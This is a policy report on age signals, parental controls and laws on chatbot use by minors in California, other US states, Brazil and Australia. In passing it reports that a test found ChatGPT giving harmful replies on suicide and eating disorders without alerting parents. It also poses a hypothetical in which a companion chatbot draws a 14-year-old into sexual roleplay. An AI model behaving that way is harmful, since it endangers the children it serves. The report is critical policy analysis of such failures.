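The legislature dropped the idea, so a companion chatbot receives no age signal when a child opens it in a browser without ever having installed its app. After that decision, EFF (2026) withdrew its opposition to AB 1856 but still called the underlying system a "problematic age-gating framework".

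Extending the signal to websites would take technical work as well as a new law. Rescorla explains that no standard exists for a browser to tell a website a user's age range. A browser could attach the range to every request, but then every site would receive it, including those with no use for it. Alternatively, a site could ask for the range when it needed it. He thinks such a standard should not be especially hard to design, though getting browser makers and websites to agree on it would take time.

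Some browsers would still ignore the rules. Anyone can build one from the public code of Chrome or Firefox and offer it from another country. Apple and Google could keep such a browser out of their app stores, but neither Apple nor Microsoft currently has comparable control over what people install on computers.

### Computers and open-source systems

Winecoff and Cooper would leave out computers because most teenagers go online on phones, where notifications and endless feeds are hardest to escape. They cite a British survey in which 90 percent of parents of 13- to 17-year-olds said their child went online with a mobile phone, compared with 59 percent for a laptop. Phones are also harder for users to modify.

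Their argument is stronger for social media than for chatbots, because a long conversation is at least as easy to type on a laptop as on a phone, and many teenagers use laptops for schoolwork. California's decision to include computers therefore addresses a gap, although the signal will be easier to evade there. A teenager can reinstall Windows and enter a new age, or install a system that sends no signal.

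Linux is the best-known system of that kind. Volunteers and companies around the world develop its many versions, and users can alter any of them. AB 1043 as first enacted made no exception for such projects. Rescorla asked whether a volunteer who contributed to one would be personally responsible for complying. The makers of MidnightBSD, an open-source operating system, and DB48X, calculator software, responded to the law by forbidding the use of their products in California.

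AB 1856 exempts anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify the software. This removes the threat to volunteers but leaves a teenager's Linux laptop outside the system. Forcing open-source projects to comply would achieve little, since a user could remove the age signal from the code.

The wording may exempt more than lawmakers intended. Novaknown's *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that the exemption applies to the distributor, not just to its open-source products. Google publishes a version of Android under an open licence, and Microsoft distributes open-source applications, so either company could argue that all its products are exempt. No court has ruled on this. A judge would probably resist a reading that exempted the companies the law was written for, but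 the legislature could remove the doubt by limiting the exemption to the open-source system itself.

Old phones are another gap. According to Rescorla, more than 40 percent of Android devices run versions that no longer receive security updates, and Google has no practical way to add an age signal to them. He recommends having the duty apply from the next substantial update. California chose fixed dates, but its good-faith protection takes account of "reasonable technical limitations", which may have much the same effect.

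### Fingerprinting and birthdays

Companies can recognise a device without knowing its owner's name by combining details such as its model, language and time zone. This is called fingerprinting, and an age range adds one more detail. Winecoff and Cooper worry more about what the range reveals when a company combines it with location or browsing history. They also point out that malicious apps have got into both major app stores. The age signal would show the makers of such an app which users are children.

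If the age signal changes from "13 to 15" to "16 or 17" on a user's 16th birthday, an app that checks it every day learns the user's exact birth date. Apple prevents this by reporting the old range until the anniversary of the day someone first entered the user's age. A user who turns 18 may therefore have to wait months for adult settings or change the age range by hand.

Alabama's app store law limits app owners to one routine check every 12 months, which would on average leave users in the wrong age range for about six months after a birthday that moves them up. California's law sets no such limit. It does not require a new request at every login, but it allows app owners to make periodic requests to stay in compliance. Whether repeated requests can reveal a user's birthday therefore depends on how each operating system provider designs its signal.

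Sending the signal to fewer apps, as the institute recommends, would do the least harm to privacy. California could do this without weakening its chatbot rules, because SB 1119 already gives companion chatbots a legal reason to request the signal.

### New York and Illinois

New York's S.8102 would go further than California's law by requiring age assurance when someone activates an internet-connected device. Rescorla expects that a typed birth date would not be enough and that users would need something like a face scan or government ID. This would make it harder for children to lie about their age, but everyone who activated a new device would have to go through the check. A version of the bill he examined also required websites to request the signal, though browsers have no standard way to send one.

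The bill places the same duties on device manufacturers, operating system providers and app stores. Winecoff and Cooper warn that three companies could then collect the same person's age, send conflicting signals or each assume that another was responsible. The bill would also require app stores to act when the phone is activated, but a rival store might not be installed by then.

Illinois has one bill of each type. HB 4140 largely follows California's approach: the operating system provider collects an age or birth date at account setup and sends apps an age category. HB 5511 groups manufacturers, operating system providers and stores together, as New York's bill does. In July 2026, Winecoff and Cooper listed the New York bill and HB 4140 as proposals and also discussed HB 5511 as a bill.

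## The case for leaving control with parents

A parental control affects only the family that uses it, whereas New York's bill could require every adult who activates a new phone to prove their age. When a mother turns off image generation on her son's ChatGPT account, nobody else's account changes, and no company has to learn other users' ages.

Ambrose argues in her August 2026 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, that policy on sexual content, long hours of use and emotional attachment to chatbots should start with parents. A parent knows how mature the child is, how closely an adult is watching and what the child wants the chatbot for, while a legislator writing one rule for all 15-year-olds does not.

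The same feature can also affect children differently. A chatbot's memory may help a pupil who uses it as a tutor, yet deepen a lonely child's attachment to a companion. Ambrose would let parents adjust such features, including how much the chatbot flatters, instead of having the law restrict them for all minors. She also doubts that a statute can define harmful content. Reasonable people disagree about whether a talk about sexual orientation is a "sexual conversation", and a company that fears a lawsuit will probably block too much. Parents can decide such questions for their own children without deciding them for other families.

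*Child Safety Through Parental Authority*, from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also starts from the differences between families. Some parents want strict controls, while others only want to hear if their child is talking about self-harm. The institute argues that AI companies give parents too few tools, so parents must either block AI entirely or allow it without seeing how their children use it. It wants Congress to require custodial accounts that let parents monitor and control their children's use, and to make companies disclose safety information regularly. A commentary in The Washington Stand, the Family Research Council's news outlet, likewise says young children should not be alone with AI systems, but it also wants guidelines for the companies that build them.

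Parental tools also have a legal advantage. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, courts blocked earlier child-safety laws on free-speech grounds partly because parental tools were available and restricted less speech.

### What ITIF proposes

ITIF's main technical proposal is a "child flag". Congress would require operating systems to let a parent mark a device's user as underage, at setup or later. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block flagged users.

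California's law requires whoever sets up the account to enter an age, whereas ITIF's flag is optional, so adults would enter nothing. California's age signal also distinguishes a 12-year-old from a 17-year-old, which lets a chatbot adapt to each, while the flag is mainly for blocking content. The flag's advantage is that it would reach websites as well as apps.

An optional flag protects only the children whose parents switch it on. Ambrose also supports rules that make chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services, and standards for chatbots that offer the services of licensed professionals. Both would protect children even if their parents never switched on the flag.

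### What parents can do now

The four best-known arrangements differ in who starts them and in how much a parent can see.

| | How it starts | What a parent can restrict | What a parent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Parent or teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts | Memory, voice, images, sensitive content, use at set hours | Settings and safety notices, but no chats |
| Gemini, under 13 | Parent turns it on in Family Link | Gemini as a whole | An email when the child first uses it |
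| Meta AI | Parent supervises the teenager's account | Time spent, range of subjects | Up to ten topics from the past week, but no messages |
| Character.AI | Teenager enters a parent's email address | Nothing, as the tool only reports activity | Weekly report of time spent and top characters |

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, linking family accounts turns on the safeguard against sensitive content. Memory, voice and image generation are also on by default, as is permission to use the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Quiet hours, during which ChatGPT will not open, are off until a parent schedules them. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing therefore gets safety notices and a content filter, but no time limit. For companion chatbots, California's SB 1119 will require memory to be off and time limits to be on unless a parent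 decides otherwise.

Google takes the opposite approach for younger children, keeping Gemini off for under-13s with supervised accounts until a parent enables it. The parent can turn it off at any time.

Meta's controls have changed several times in a year. In October 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025) promised in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, but Fortune (2025) reported that they would not be able to turn off Meta's general assistant. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* now says that under-18s cannot chat with AI characters.

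Parents can see the broad subjects their teenager discusses with the assistant, such as school or health, and within health, whether a question concerned fitness or mental health. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains that a topic appears even if the assistant refused to answer. The teenager can see the same list. Parents can also choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, in which the assistant declines more requests.

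Character.AI's parental tool, a weekly email report, has lost much of its purpose. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) described the tool when the company introduced it in March 2025, after lawsuits from parents. Eight months later, Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the reports as still available, but for teenagers who gave their true age, they can now cover only features such as videos and stories.

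### How a teenager can leave

A teenager can unlink their ChatGPT account from a parent's at any time. OpenAI tells the parent, who then loses control of the settings and stops receiving safety notices. OpenAI still applies its teenage protections, which do not depend on a parent being involved.

Google is stricter and does not let supervised users end supervision until they are old enough to manage their own account in their country.

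Futurism found in 2025 that teenagers on Character.AI could turn off the weekly report to their parents. When its reporters did so, the parent got an email. But a new account needed only a working email address, and a parent would receive no report on an account they didn't know about. The company's safety pages, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, now say that a parent has to confirm before the reports stop.

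Ambrose argues against legal time limits because children can avoid them by opening several accounts or borrowing a parent's or a friend's. But a limit set by a parent is just as easy to avoid. It helps most when the child accepts it or the parent also controls the device.

### How many families use the controls

The available figures on parental controls cover phones and social media better than chatbots. For example, 47 percent of parents used smartphone controls in research that Virginia's legislative staff cited. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Online Safety Controls*, a background paper for a committee hearing, calls the tools underused, hard to navigate and often ineffective. It also says they are scattered across dozens of separate products, so a parent whose child uses Instagram, Roblox and two chatbots has four systems to learn.

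In April 2026 Meta announced that the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year, but it did not give the number. The share of teenagers could have risen from 1 percent to just over 2 percent, or from 20 percent to just over 40 percent. Enrolment also does not show whether parents look at the information or change any settings.

Evidence on whether the controls make children safer is weaker still. Simply comparing supervised and unsupervised teenagers would be misleading, because parents who set up controls probably also talk to their children more about what they do online. To test this convincingly, researchers would need to offer some randomly chosen families help with the controls and then follow both groups.

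### Whether the alerts arrive

Parents may know their child well and still not know what the child tells a chatbot. Adam Raine's parents allege that nobody told them about his flagged messages. OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, five months after his death.

ChatGPT can now notify a linked parent about a serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, or an account closure over violence. Trained reviewers check self-harm and eating-disorder concerns before a notice goes out, and the notice describes the type of concern without quoting the chat. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a similar system, launched in July for supervising parents in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Software flags a conversation and a person reviews it. If the teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway and accepts that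 some alerts will be false.

*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa) describes an October 2026 test of ChatGPT's alerts by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group. Researchers created four accounts for supposed 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland, and linked each to a parent account. From each account, they asked the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse.

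The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts had still received nothing at least five days after the test ended. No parent received an alert about eating disorders, even though the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first replies on that subject harmful. Across all subjects, they judged 49 of 120 first replies harmful. After they followed up on each of the other 71 questions for up to 20 minutes, the total rose to 98.

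Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail or to show that OpenAI treats countries differently. The alerts are also meant to flag signs that a teenager is in danger, not bad answers, and reviewers may have decided that a list of questions did not come from a child in crisis. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that researchers do not apply the same method consistently to other companies' products. Still, a parent in the test who received no alert could not tell from that whether the teenager was in danger.

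A second group, the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, got different results, which suggests that an account's history matters. It received an eating-disorder alert on a paid, linked account, but reported that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. On new linked accounts, up to an hour of conversation about eating disorders or suicide could pass without an alert. If that holds generally, parents are least likely to be warned in the first weeks, even though they may have linked the accounts because they were already worried.

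### The CHATBOT Act

A federal bill would turn voluntary controls into a legal requirement. Republican Senators Ted Cruz and John Curtis and Democratic Senators Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff introduced the *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, in April. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) says it would let parents limit harmful features and guide how chatbots interact with their children. Like the GUARD Act, it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

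Under the bill, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent can manage. For users aged 13 to 17, the company would have to notify a parent and get verifiable consent before opening an account, and offer the parent a family account. It would also have to close existing accounts that lacked the required consent or family account.

A family account would let the parent:

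- limit time, and turn off notifications, rewards, purchases and unprompted messages;
- decide how long the chatbot can draw on what the child has told it;
- read a full record of the child's conversations, with tools to analyse them;
- receive an alert when the child tries to get around a setting.

Every setting would start at its most protective level. If a teenager's parent consented but did not open a family account, the company would have to fix the time, notification and similar settings at that level. This partly answers the objection that few parents use controls, because the strict settings would apply even if the parent did nothing after consenting. But the bill does not define the most protective time limit. Read literally, it could be zero minutes, so a regulator would have to set a sensible figure.

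Companies would have these duties only if they knew a user's age, or if the circumstances fairly implied it. A company might meet that test if a user told its chatbot about their ninth-grade teacher. The bill covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, which could leave out Meta AI inside Instagram. It also defines a user as someone with an account, so it would not cover a child who chats without logging in.

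The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the law. Two years after it took effect, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would have to report how many families had opened accounts and how well each control worked, figures the present debate lacks.

### One model of parenting

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposes the CHATBOT Act. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects that Congress would decide how families should supervise their children and make every covered company build the same monitoring system. The system would treat an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old much the same. EFF points out that the government does not require a 17-year-old to get a parent's permission to borrow a library book or search Google.

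The case for parental choice counts against a bill presented as supporting it. Under the bill, a mother who wants her 17-year-old to use an assistant freely would first have to prove that she is the child's mother. If her child were 12, her consent would not be enough, because a family account would be compulsory.

The objection is somewhat weaker for teenagers, because their parents could consent without opening a family account and would then have no access to the chats. But the strict settings would stay locked, so a parent who wanted to relax them for a 17-year-old would have to open the monitoring account. The sponsors could fix this by letting parents relax the settings without getting access to the chats.

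Critics also disagree about age checks. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* says that adults would have to hand over identifying information to prove they are not minors, but the bill states that it requires no age verification. EFF argues more carefully that a company facing penalties for failing to identify a minor would choose to check everyone. A looser test for what the company should have known would increase the pressure to do so.

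Ambrose credits the bill with recognising the parent's role but opposes its time limits, its ban on targeted advertising and its provisions on chat records.

### Parents who cannot help, or who are the danger

The claim that parents know best depends on parents having time, some technical skill and good intentions. A teenager in foster care may have no adult who would think of linking accounts. ChatGPT allows only one linked parent at a time, so when parents have separated, one gets the notices and the other may hear nothing.

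Giving parents access to chats can also put a child at risk. Ambrose herself warns about records reaching parents who "do not have their best interests in mind". A girl who tells a chatbot that her stepfather hits her is in more danger if he can read the conversation. The CHATBOT Act makes no exception for this, whereas SB 1119 forbids a crisis notice to a parent when it could seriously endanger the child.

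A notice that names only the type of concern reduces this danger but does not remove it, because a violent parent may punish a child for being suicidal. Reviewers at OpenAI and Meta could look for signs of abuse at home before contacting anyone. Companies could also let a teenager nominate another trusted adult, as OpenAI already lets adult users choose someone to be told if they appear suicidal.

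### What a teenager loses

Many teenagers take questions to a chatbot because they do not want to ask them at home. Ambrose cites a 2025 study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice, and she notes that some ask them about sexuality or relationships because talking in person feels unsafe. If they expect a parent to read the chat, some will stop asking, and others will move to a product without controls, which may also have weaker safeguards.

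Topic lists and crisis alerts are a reasonable compromise. Larry Magid, who heads the internet safety group ConnectSafely, supported Meta's alerts, arguing that teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know when a child may be at risk. A parent who sees "mental health" on a list learns enough to start a conversation, although a teenager who doesn't want that conversation may still avoid the subject.

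Stored chats are also a risk when a company fails. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 to seek a buyer, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says the platform will close if no suitable bid appears. Brinsa reports that the $10 million opening bid for the app covers users' chat histories and depends on a court order allowing their transfer without asking users again. State attorneys general have told the judge that the sale must first address the privacy and protection of minors, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

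EFF fears that the CHATBOT Act would create more archives of teenagers' conversations. Chatbot companies already keep these histories, but the bill would stop a company from protecting teenagers by keeping no record. A bill could instead require alerts and topic summaries and set a date for deleting the conversations behind them.

### Who gets the blame

If a company offers controls and a family doesn't use them, the company can say after a tragedy that the parents had the means to prevent it. OpenAI has made a related argument about parental consent in the Raine case. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told lawmakers that parental controls are "the very, very minimum" and do not deal with the systemic problem. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, found that child-safety experts would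 not trust such products until OpenAI had proved it deserved their trust.

Parents can set hours and turn off features, but they cannot retrain a model or fix an alert system that fails to notify them. A parent who allowed a child to use ChatGPT for homework did not agree to let it discuss methods of suicide, and courts can treat the two separately.

Legislators could make that separation explicit by stating that a parent's consent, or failure to use a control, is no defence for a company whose product was unsafe. The CHATBOT Act contains no such provision. It also gives families no right to sue, so a court would have to decide the legal effect of a parent's consent in a case brought under another law.

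## The case for dividing the duty, and the risk that nobody holds it

A parent who has linked accounts, set quiet hours and turned off memory still depends on a company to send alerts. An operating system provider can pass on a child's age but cannot change how a chatbot behaves. The deployer can change the chatbot but may not know that a child is using it. Supporters of a divided duty conclude that the law should give each party the part it does best and make sure that information reaches the party that can act on it.

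California's chatbot rules divide the duty, and Brazil and Australia also spread duties across several kinds of company. Opponents worry that a shared duty lets each company blame the others.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The economics of accident law offers a way to decide who should do what. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test to ask which party is best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer.

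How the law assigns the duty matters most when the parties cannot bargain. A deployer can negotiate with its model supplier over who tests what, but a 14-year-old cannot negotiate with either company.

A parent setting up a phone already knows the child's age, whereas a deployer would have to estimate it or ask for a document. Once the phone stores the age, sending it to 40 apps takes little more work than sending it to one. But a parent cannot change what the chatbot remembers, while the deployer can with one setting. The deployer also sees how children use the product, which it needs to know to judge whether a change is worthwhile.

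| Step | Party that can do it most cheaply | Why that party cannot do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the child's true age | Parent | Cannot change the product |
| Sending the age to many apps | Operating system provider | Sees little of what happens inside an app |
| Refusing an app that is adult throughout | App store provider | Cannot block flirtation and keep homework help |
| Keeping abuse images out of training data | Model developer | Seldom knows the user's age or the product |
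| Limiting hours, notifications and memory | Deployer | Often has to get the user's age from someone else |

Calabresi's test is simplest to apply when either of two parties could prevent an accident alone. Child safeguards for AI depend on each other. An age signal protects nobody if the deployer ignores it, and a deployer's rules for teenagers do nothing for a teenager it mistakes for an adult. The test can therefore identify who should take each step, but not who should be responsible for the harm when one of them fails.

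Dividing the duty also leaves room for self-interest. Nobody has published reliable figures for what each step costs, so every company can claim that another could do the work more cheaply. A company adding up its own costs will also leave out harm to other people, such as the loss of privacy for adults when a store checks everyone's age.

### How California joins the parts

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote California's age-signal act and co-wrote SB 1119, the chatbot law, with two other legislators. The two laws are meant to work together. *A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release from the three legislators, lists the age signal as SB 1119's method of age assurance.

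Suppose a mother sets up a phone for her 15-year-old daughter and enters the right birth date. When the girl opens a companion chatbot, the phone sends the company running it her age range, 13 to 15. From July 2027, that company will have to apply the safeguards for children, including the daily time limit. If her mother finds the limit too strict, she can change it. The mother supplies the age and judges what suits her daughter, the phone passes on the age range, and the deployer changes the product.

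If the girl uses only a browser on a library computer, the chatbot company gets no age signal. For such cases, the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires the company to use the test in an older California law on addictive social media feeds. From January 2027, that test requires a reasonable determination that the user is not a minor. This partly fills the browser gap in the age-signal act, although the company has to make the determination itself.

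The company's other option, treating every user as a child, is more useful on the web than in a phone app, because an app's owner has to request the phone's age signal anyway. Once that signal shows that a user is an adult, the company knows enough to let them relax the settings.

Because the duty to determine age has no delayed start date, unlike the safeguards, it appears that operators must start determining age in January 2027, six months before they must treat children any differently.

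### Three safeguards that depend on one signal

Dividing the duty is attractive partly because one safeguard can catch what another misses. Suppose that 1,000 minors each have one dangerous conversation with a chatbot, and that the model's rules for teenagers, the deployer's filter and an alert to a parent each miss 20 percent of these conversations. If the failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one safeguard does not change the chance of a miss by another, all three would miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of the conversations, or 8 of the 1,000.

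Now suppose that all three safeguards switch on only when the phone reports that the user is a minor, and that the phone has the wrong age for 15 percent of minors. Those 150 children get no protection. The safeguards also miss 0.8 percent of the other 850, or about 7 children, so about 157 of the 1,000 are unprotected.

The figures are invented, but they can show which improvements would help most.

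| Arrangement | Unprotected children per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards, no age signal needed | 8 |
| All three depend on a signal that is wrong for 15 percent | 157 |
| The same, with a fourth safeguard that also depends on the signal | 151 |
| The same three, but the deployer's own check catches half of the wrong ages | 82 |
| The same three, but the signal is wrong for only 5 percent | 58 |
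| The same three, but one of them works for users of every age | 37 |

Adding a fourth safeguard that relies on the same signal helps only six more children, whereas making one of the existing three work for everyone helps 120, even though the signal is just as unreliable.

An average error rate can also understate the problem on the riskiest products. Children who want an adult companion app have the strongest reason to enter a false age. If an app excludes everyone whose phone reports a minor, nearly all the children left on it will have phones that report the wrong age. Safeguards that turn on only when a phone reports a minor would then protect almost none of them.

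SB 1119 has this weakness because an operator that excludes children does not have to build the law's safeguards for them. A 14-year-old who gets in with an adult's phone is protected only by what remains of SB 243, mainly the suicide and self-harm protocol that covers users of any age. That protocol is important because it is the only layer that still applies when a user gives a false birth year.

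### When the signal becomes a defence

An age signal can create or prevent liability, depending on the age it reports. In California, a report of "13 to 15" gives the app's owner actual knowledge that the user is a minor. If the phone reports "adult", the owner has evidence that it had no reason to act.

The California Legislature's *AB 1043 Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) describes the system as a way for app owners to rely on a real-time indicator of age when they comply with other state laws. Few companies would use an age signal that left them liable for other people's mistakes. In GovBuddy's copy of the amended act, the good-faith protection covers wrong signals and also shields an operating system provider or store from liability for anything the app's owner does, and the app's owner from liability for anything the operating system provider does.

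Suppose a 14-year-old inherits an older cousin's phone, which is still set to an adult's age, and a companion chatbot draws the child into sexual roleplay. The operating system provider asked for an age when the cousin set up the phone, and it reported the answer accurately. The app store passed the age signal to the chatbot company, which treated the user as an adult. The model's supplier has no duty under either law, and the cousin never lied. Every company may have complied, but the child had no protection.

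If the child had mentioned ninth grade to the chatbot, the family could still argue that the company ignored clear and convincing information about the child's age and therefore did not act in good faith. The family could also sue for negligence or defective design. SB 1119 expressly preserves an operator's duties under other laws, but it is unclear whether the age-signal act's protection for good faith also covers such a claim, so California courts will have to decide.

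Companies might also do too much. EFF argued in July 2026 that fines of up to $7,500 per child would push operating system providers and app stores to verify ages, which the act does not require. The good-faith protection should weaken that pressure, because a provider that passes on a false birth date has not broken the act. But a cautious company might still check documents to prove its good faith.

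Lawmakers can let companies share the work while holding one named party answerable for the result. Winecoff and Cooper would choose the deployer, as the GUARD Act does. The chosen party needs enough control to prevent the harm. In the case of the inherited phone, that favours the deployer, which could have noticed the child's age in the conversation or kept its chatbot from starting sexual roleplay with anyone who had not asked for it.

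### Brazil's digital statute

Brazil has gone further than California in making companies responsible for each other's failures. Its Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents, usually called the ECA Digital, became law in September 2025 and took effect in March 2026. It covers any digital product or service aimed at minors or likely to attract them, wherever the company is based. That definition includes operating systems, app stores and chatbots.

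Brazilian law requires app stores and operating system providers to establish users' ages by proportionate and auditable means, offer parental controls and send an age signal to apps (Ministry of Human Rights and Citizenship, 2025, English translation). A minor needs a parent's consent to download an app, and a store may not treat a parent's silence as consent. The services that receive the signal must also have their own means of keeping children away from unsuitable content, whatever the store or operating system provider has done.

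The law deals with companies blaming one another through joint and several liability, which usually lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. The companies then have to divide the loss among themselves. A Brazilian family would not need to prove which company failed before recovering anything.

Under the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026), which implements the law, a service whose own age check conflicts with the signal must apply whichever result protects the child more. The service remains responsible for whether its protections work, even when it receives a signal. Services that people reach through a browser must also establish age, and may use a signal from the operating system, the store or another digital service.

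| | California | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| How the device learns the age | The person setting up the account enters it | The user declares it, and the store or operating system provider checks it by a reliable method |
| Parent's consent to a minor's download | Not required | Required |
| If the signal and the service's information disagree | The signal prevails unless the other information is clear and convincing | The more protective answer prevails |
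| If the signal is wrong | Companies that acted in good faith are protected | The service remains responsible for its own protections, and liability is shared |
| Largest penalty | $7,500 per child under the signal act; $15,000 under SB 1119 | R$50 million per violation, or a ban on operating |

One advantage of Brazil's approach is that a service with its own check can catch children whom the phone has misclassified. In the example, this cut the unprotected group from 157 to 82. The gain depends on the two checks failing for different children. If both rely on the same borrowed identity card, the second adds nothing.

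A separate article of the decree covers generative AI systems that talk with users in ordinary language. Their suppliers must make clear to minors that the system is artificial, prevent behavioural manipulation, assess risks to children's safety and health, and build in safeguards. Because the article names language models as well as conversational agents, it may cover a company that only trains a model, though a firm that sells solely to other businesses could argue that children are unlikely to use its product directly. The decree also treats sexually explicit dialogue with an automated system as pornography, so the supplier of an erotic chatbot must verify users' ages itself and cannot rely on a typed birthdate.

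Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD, enforces the law and started with the companies that run app stores and operating systems. Its *Eca Digital (English)* (2026) explains that a few companies dominate these markets, so even narrow action against them can affect many services. ANPD asked Apple, Google and Microsoft to document by July 2026 how their age checks worked. It planned to extend monitoring to other sectors from August and to begin its main enforcement work in January 2027. In October it published a guide to which companies must comply, and *Nem apps para adultos escapam* (Mozelli, 2026) reports that even apps meant for adults are covered.

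The law has already changed products outside Brazil. Google cited it in July 2026 when it opened its Play age-signal tool to all app makers, according to *Google atualiza Play Store com base no ECA Digital* (Gonçalves, 2026). Brazil, Canada and Australia were to get the tool by mid-August, ahead of other countries.

Joint liability burdens small companies. If Apple could be liable for harm done by a companion app from a three-person company, it has a reason to reject such apps or demand insurance their makers cannot afford. Some supporters would welcome fewer companion apps, but small makers of homework tools would face the same pressure. Enforcement has barely begun, so it is uncertain how far Brazilian courts will take the provision.

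### Australia's industry codes

Australia divides the work by industry. Under its Online Safety Act, industry associations draft a code for each kind of service, and the eSafety Commissioner registers the code if it protects the public well enough. Registered codes are binding, and breaking one can cost a company up to A$49.5 million. In September 2025 the commissioner registered codes that cover app stores, makers of devices and operating systems, social media and AI companions, among others. They took effect in March 2026.

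Each industry has its own duties. App stores have to keep minors from downloading apps rated 18+. The code for devices deals mainly with safety settings and tools for parents. A companion chatbot that can produce sexually explicit material, or content encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, must keep that material from children, normally by checking ages.

Separate codes make it harder for a company to claim that a duty belongs to someone else. The store and the chatbot company each have to stop the child, so a child who gets past one still has to get past the other. But the codes are narrower than California's law because they start from harmful material. A chatbot that keeps a lonely 14-year-old talking until 3 a.m. about nothing explicit would conflict far more with SB 1119's time limits than with Australia's codes.

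Letting companies draft their own rules also uses what they know about their products, but they may write rules they already meet. The commissioner can refuse to register a weak code and impose a standard instead, which gives the industry a reason to offer more than the minimum.

### Who lobbied for which placement

Companies have mostly favoured rules that put the hardest work on someone else. Jones reports that Meta, X and Snap, which run apps but no major phone store, praised Utah's law, which makes stores verify ages and ask parents for consent. Google, which owns a store and an operating system, opposed the Utah and Texas laws but called California's bill, which requires no verification, "one of the most thoughtful approaches we've seen thus far". Meta also backed the California bill, because it would still centralise the age question in stores and operating systems.

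Apple objected to the Texas law, and CCIA, which represents Apple and Google, took the challenge to the Supreme Court. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Meta had helped fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for app store laws in the name of parents. Google and OpenAI also belong to Chamber of Progress, the group that objected to Hawaii's chatbot bill.

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT itself, could not easily pass the duty to someone else and instead tried to shape the rules for deployers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) recounts that in early 2026 OpenAI joined Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, to propose a California ballot measure on chatbots. The measure covered age assurance, risk assessments, content limits, privacy, audits and enforcement. Child-safety and civil society groups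 attacked both the measure and the idea of a company writing its own regulations. Children Now, an advocacy group, found "numerous loopholes" in the measure. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the effort, and legislators used its framework as a starting point for SB 1119.

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce then opposed the bill unless legislators removed requirements the coalition considered too prescriptive. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that startups would bear disproportionate costs.

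The June version was stricter than the law that passed. It required audits every year instead of every two years and allowed punitive damages. It also required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm, whereas the notice requirement in the final law mainly concerns suicide and self-harm. Industry pressure probably explains some of these changes but not all of them, since Oakland Privacy, a group that wanted the bill to protect adults as well, had also asked for audits every two years.

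A company's self-interest does not make its argument wrong. Meta is right that one check is less work than hundreds, and Apple is right that a weather app does not need one. But their positions show which burdens they want to avoid more clearly than they show who can best protect children. No large company in these disputes has campaigned for a duty on the firms that supply models to others.

### The House package

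Congress has had the same argument over how much a company must answer for. On June 29, 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combines about a dozen bills. The act would turn on the strongest privacy and safety settings for minors on social media, block private messaging for children under 13, require age verification on pornographic sites and add safeguards for minors who use AI chatbots (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The chatbot provisions include new parental controls, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

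The House left out a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to users. The competing Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would give platforms such a duty to protect minors from harms including eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The House version requires "reasonable policies" on a shorter list of harms, including violent threats, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol.

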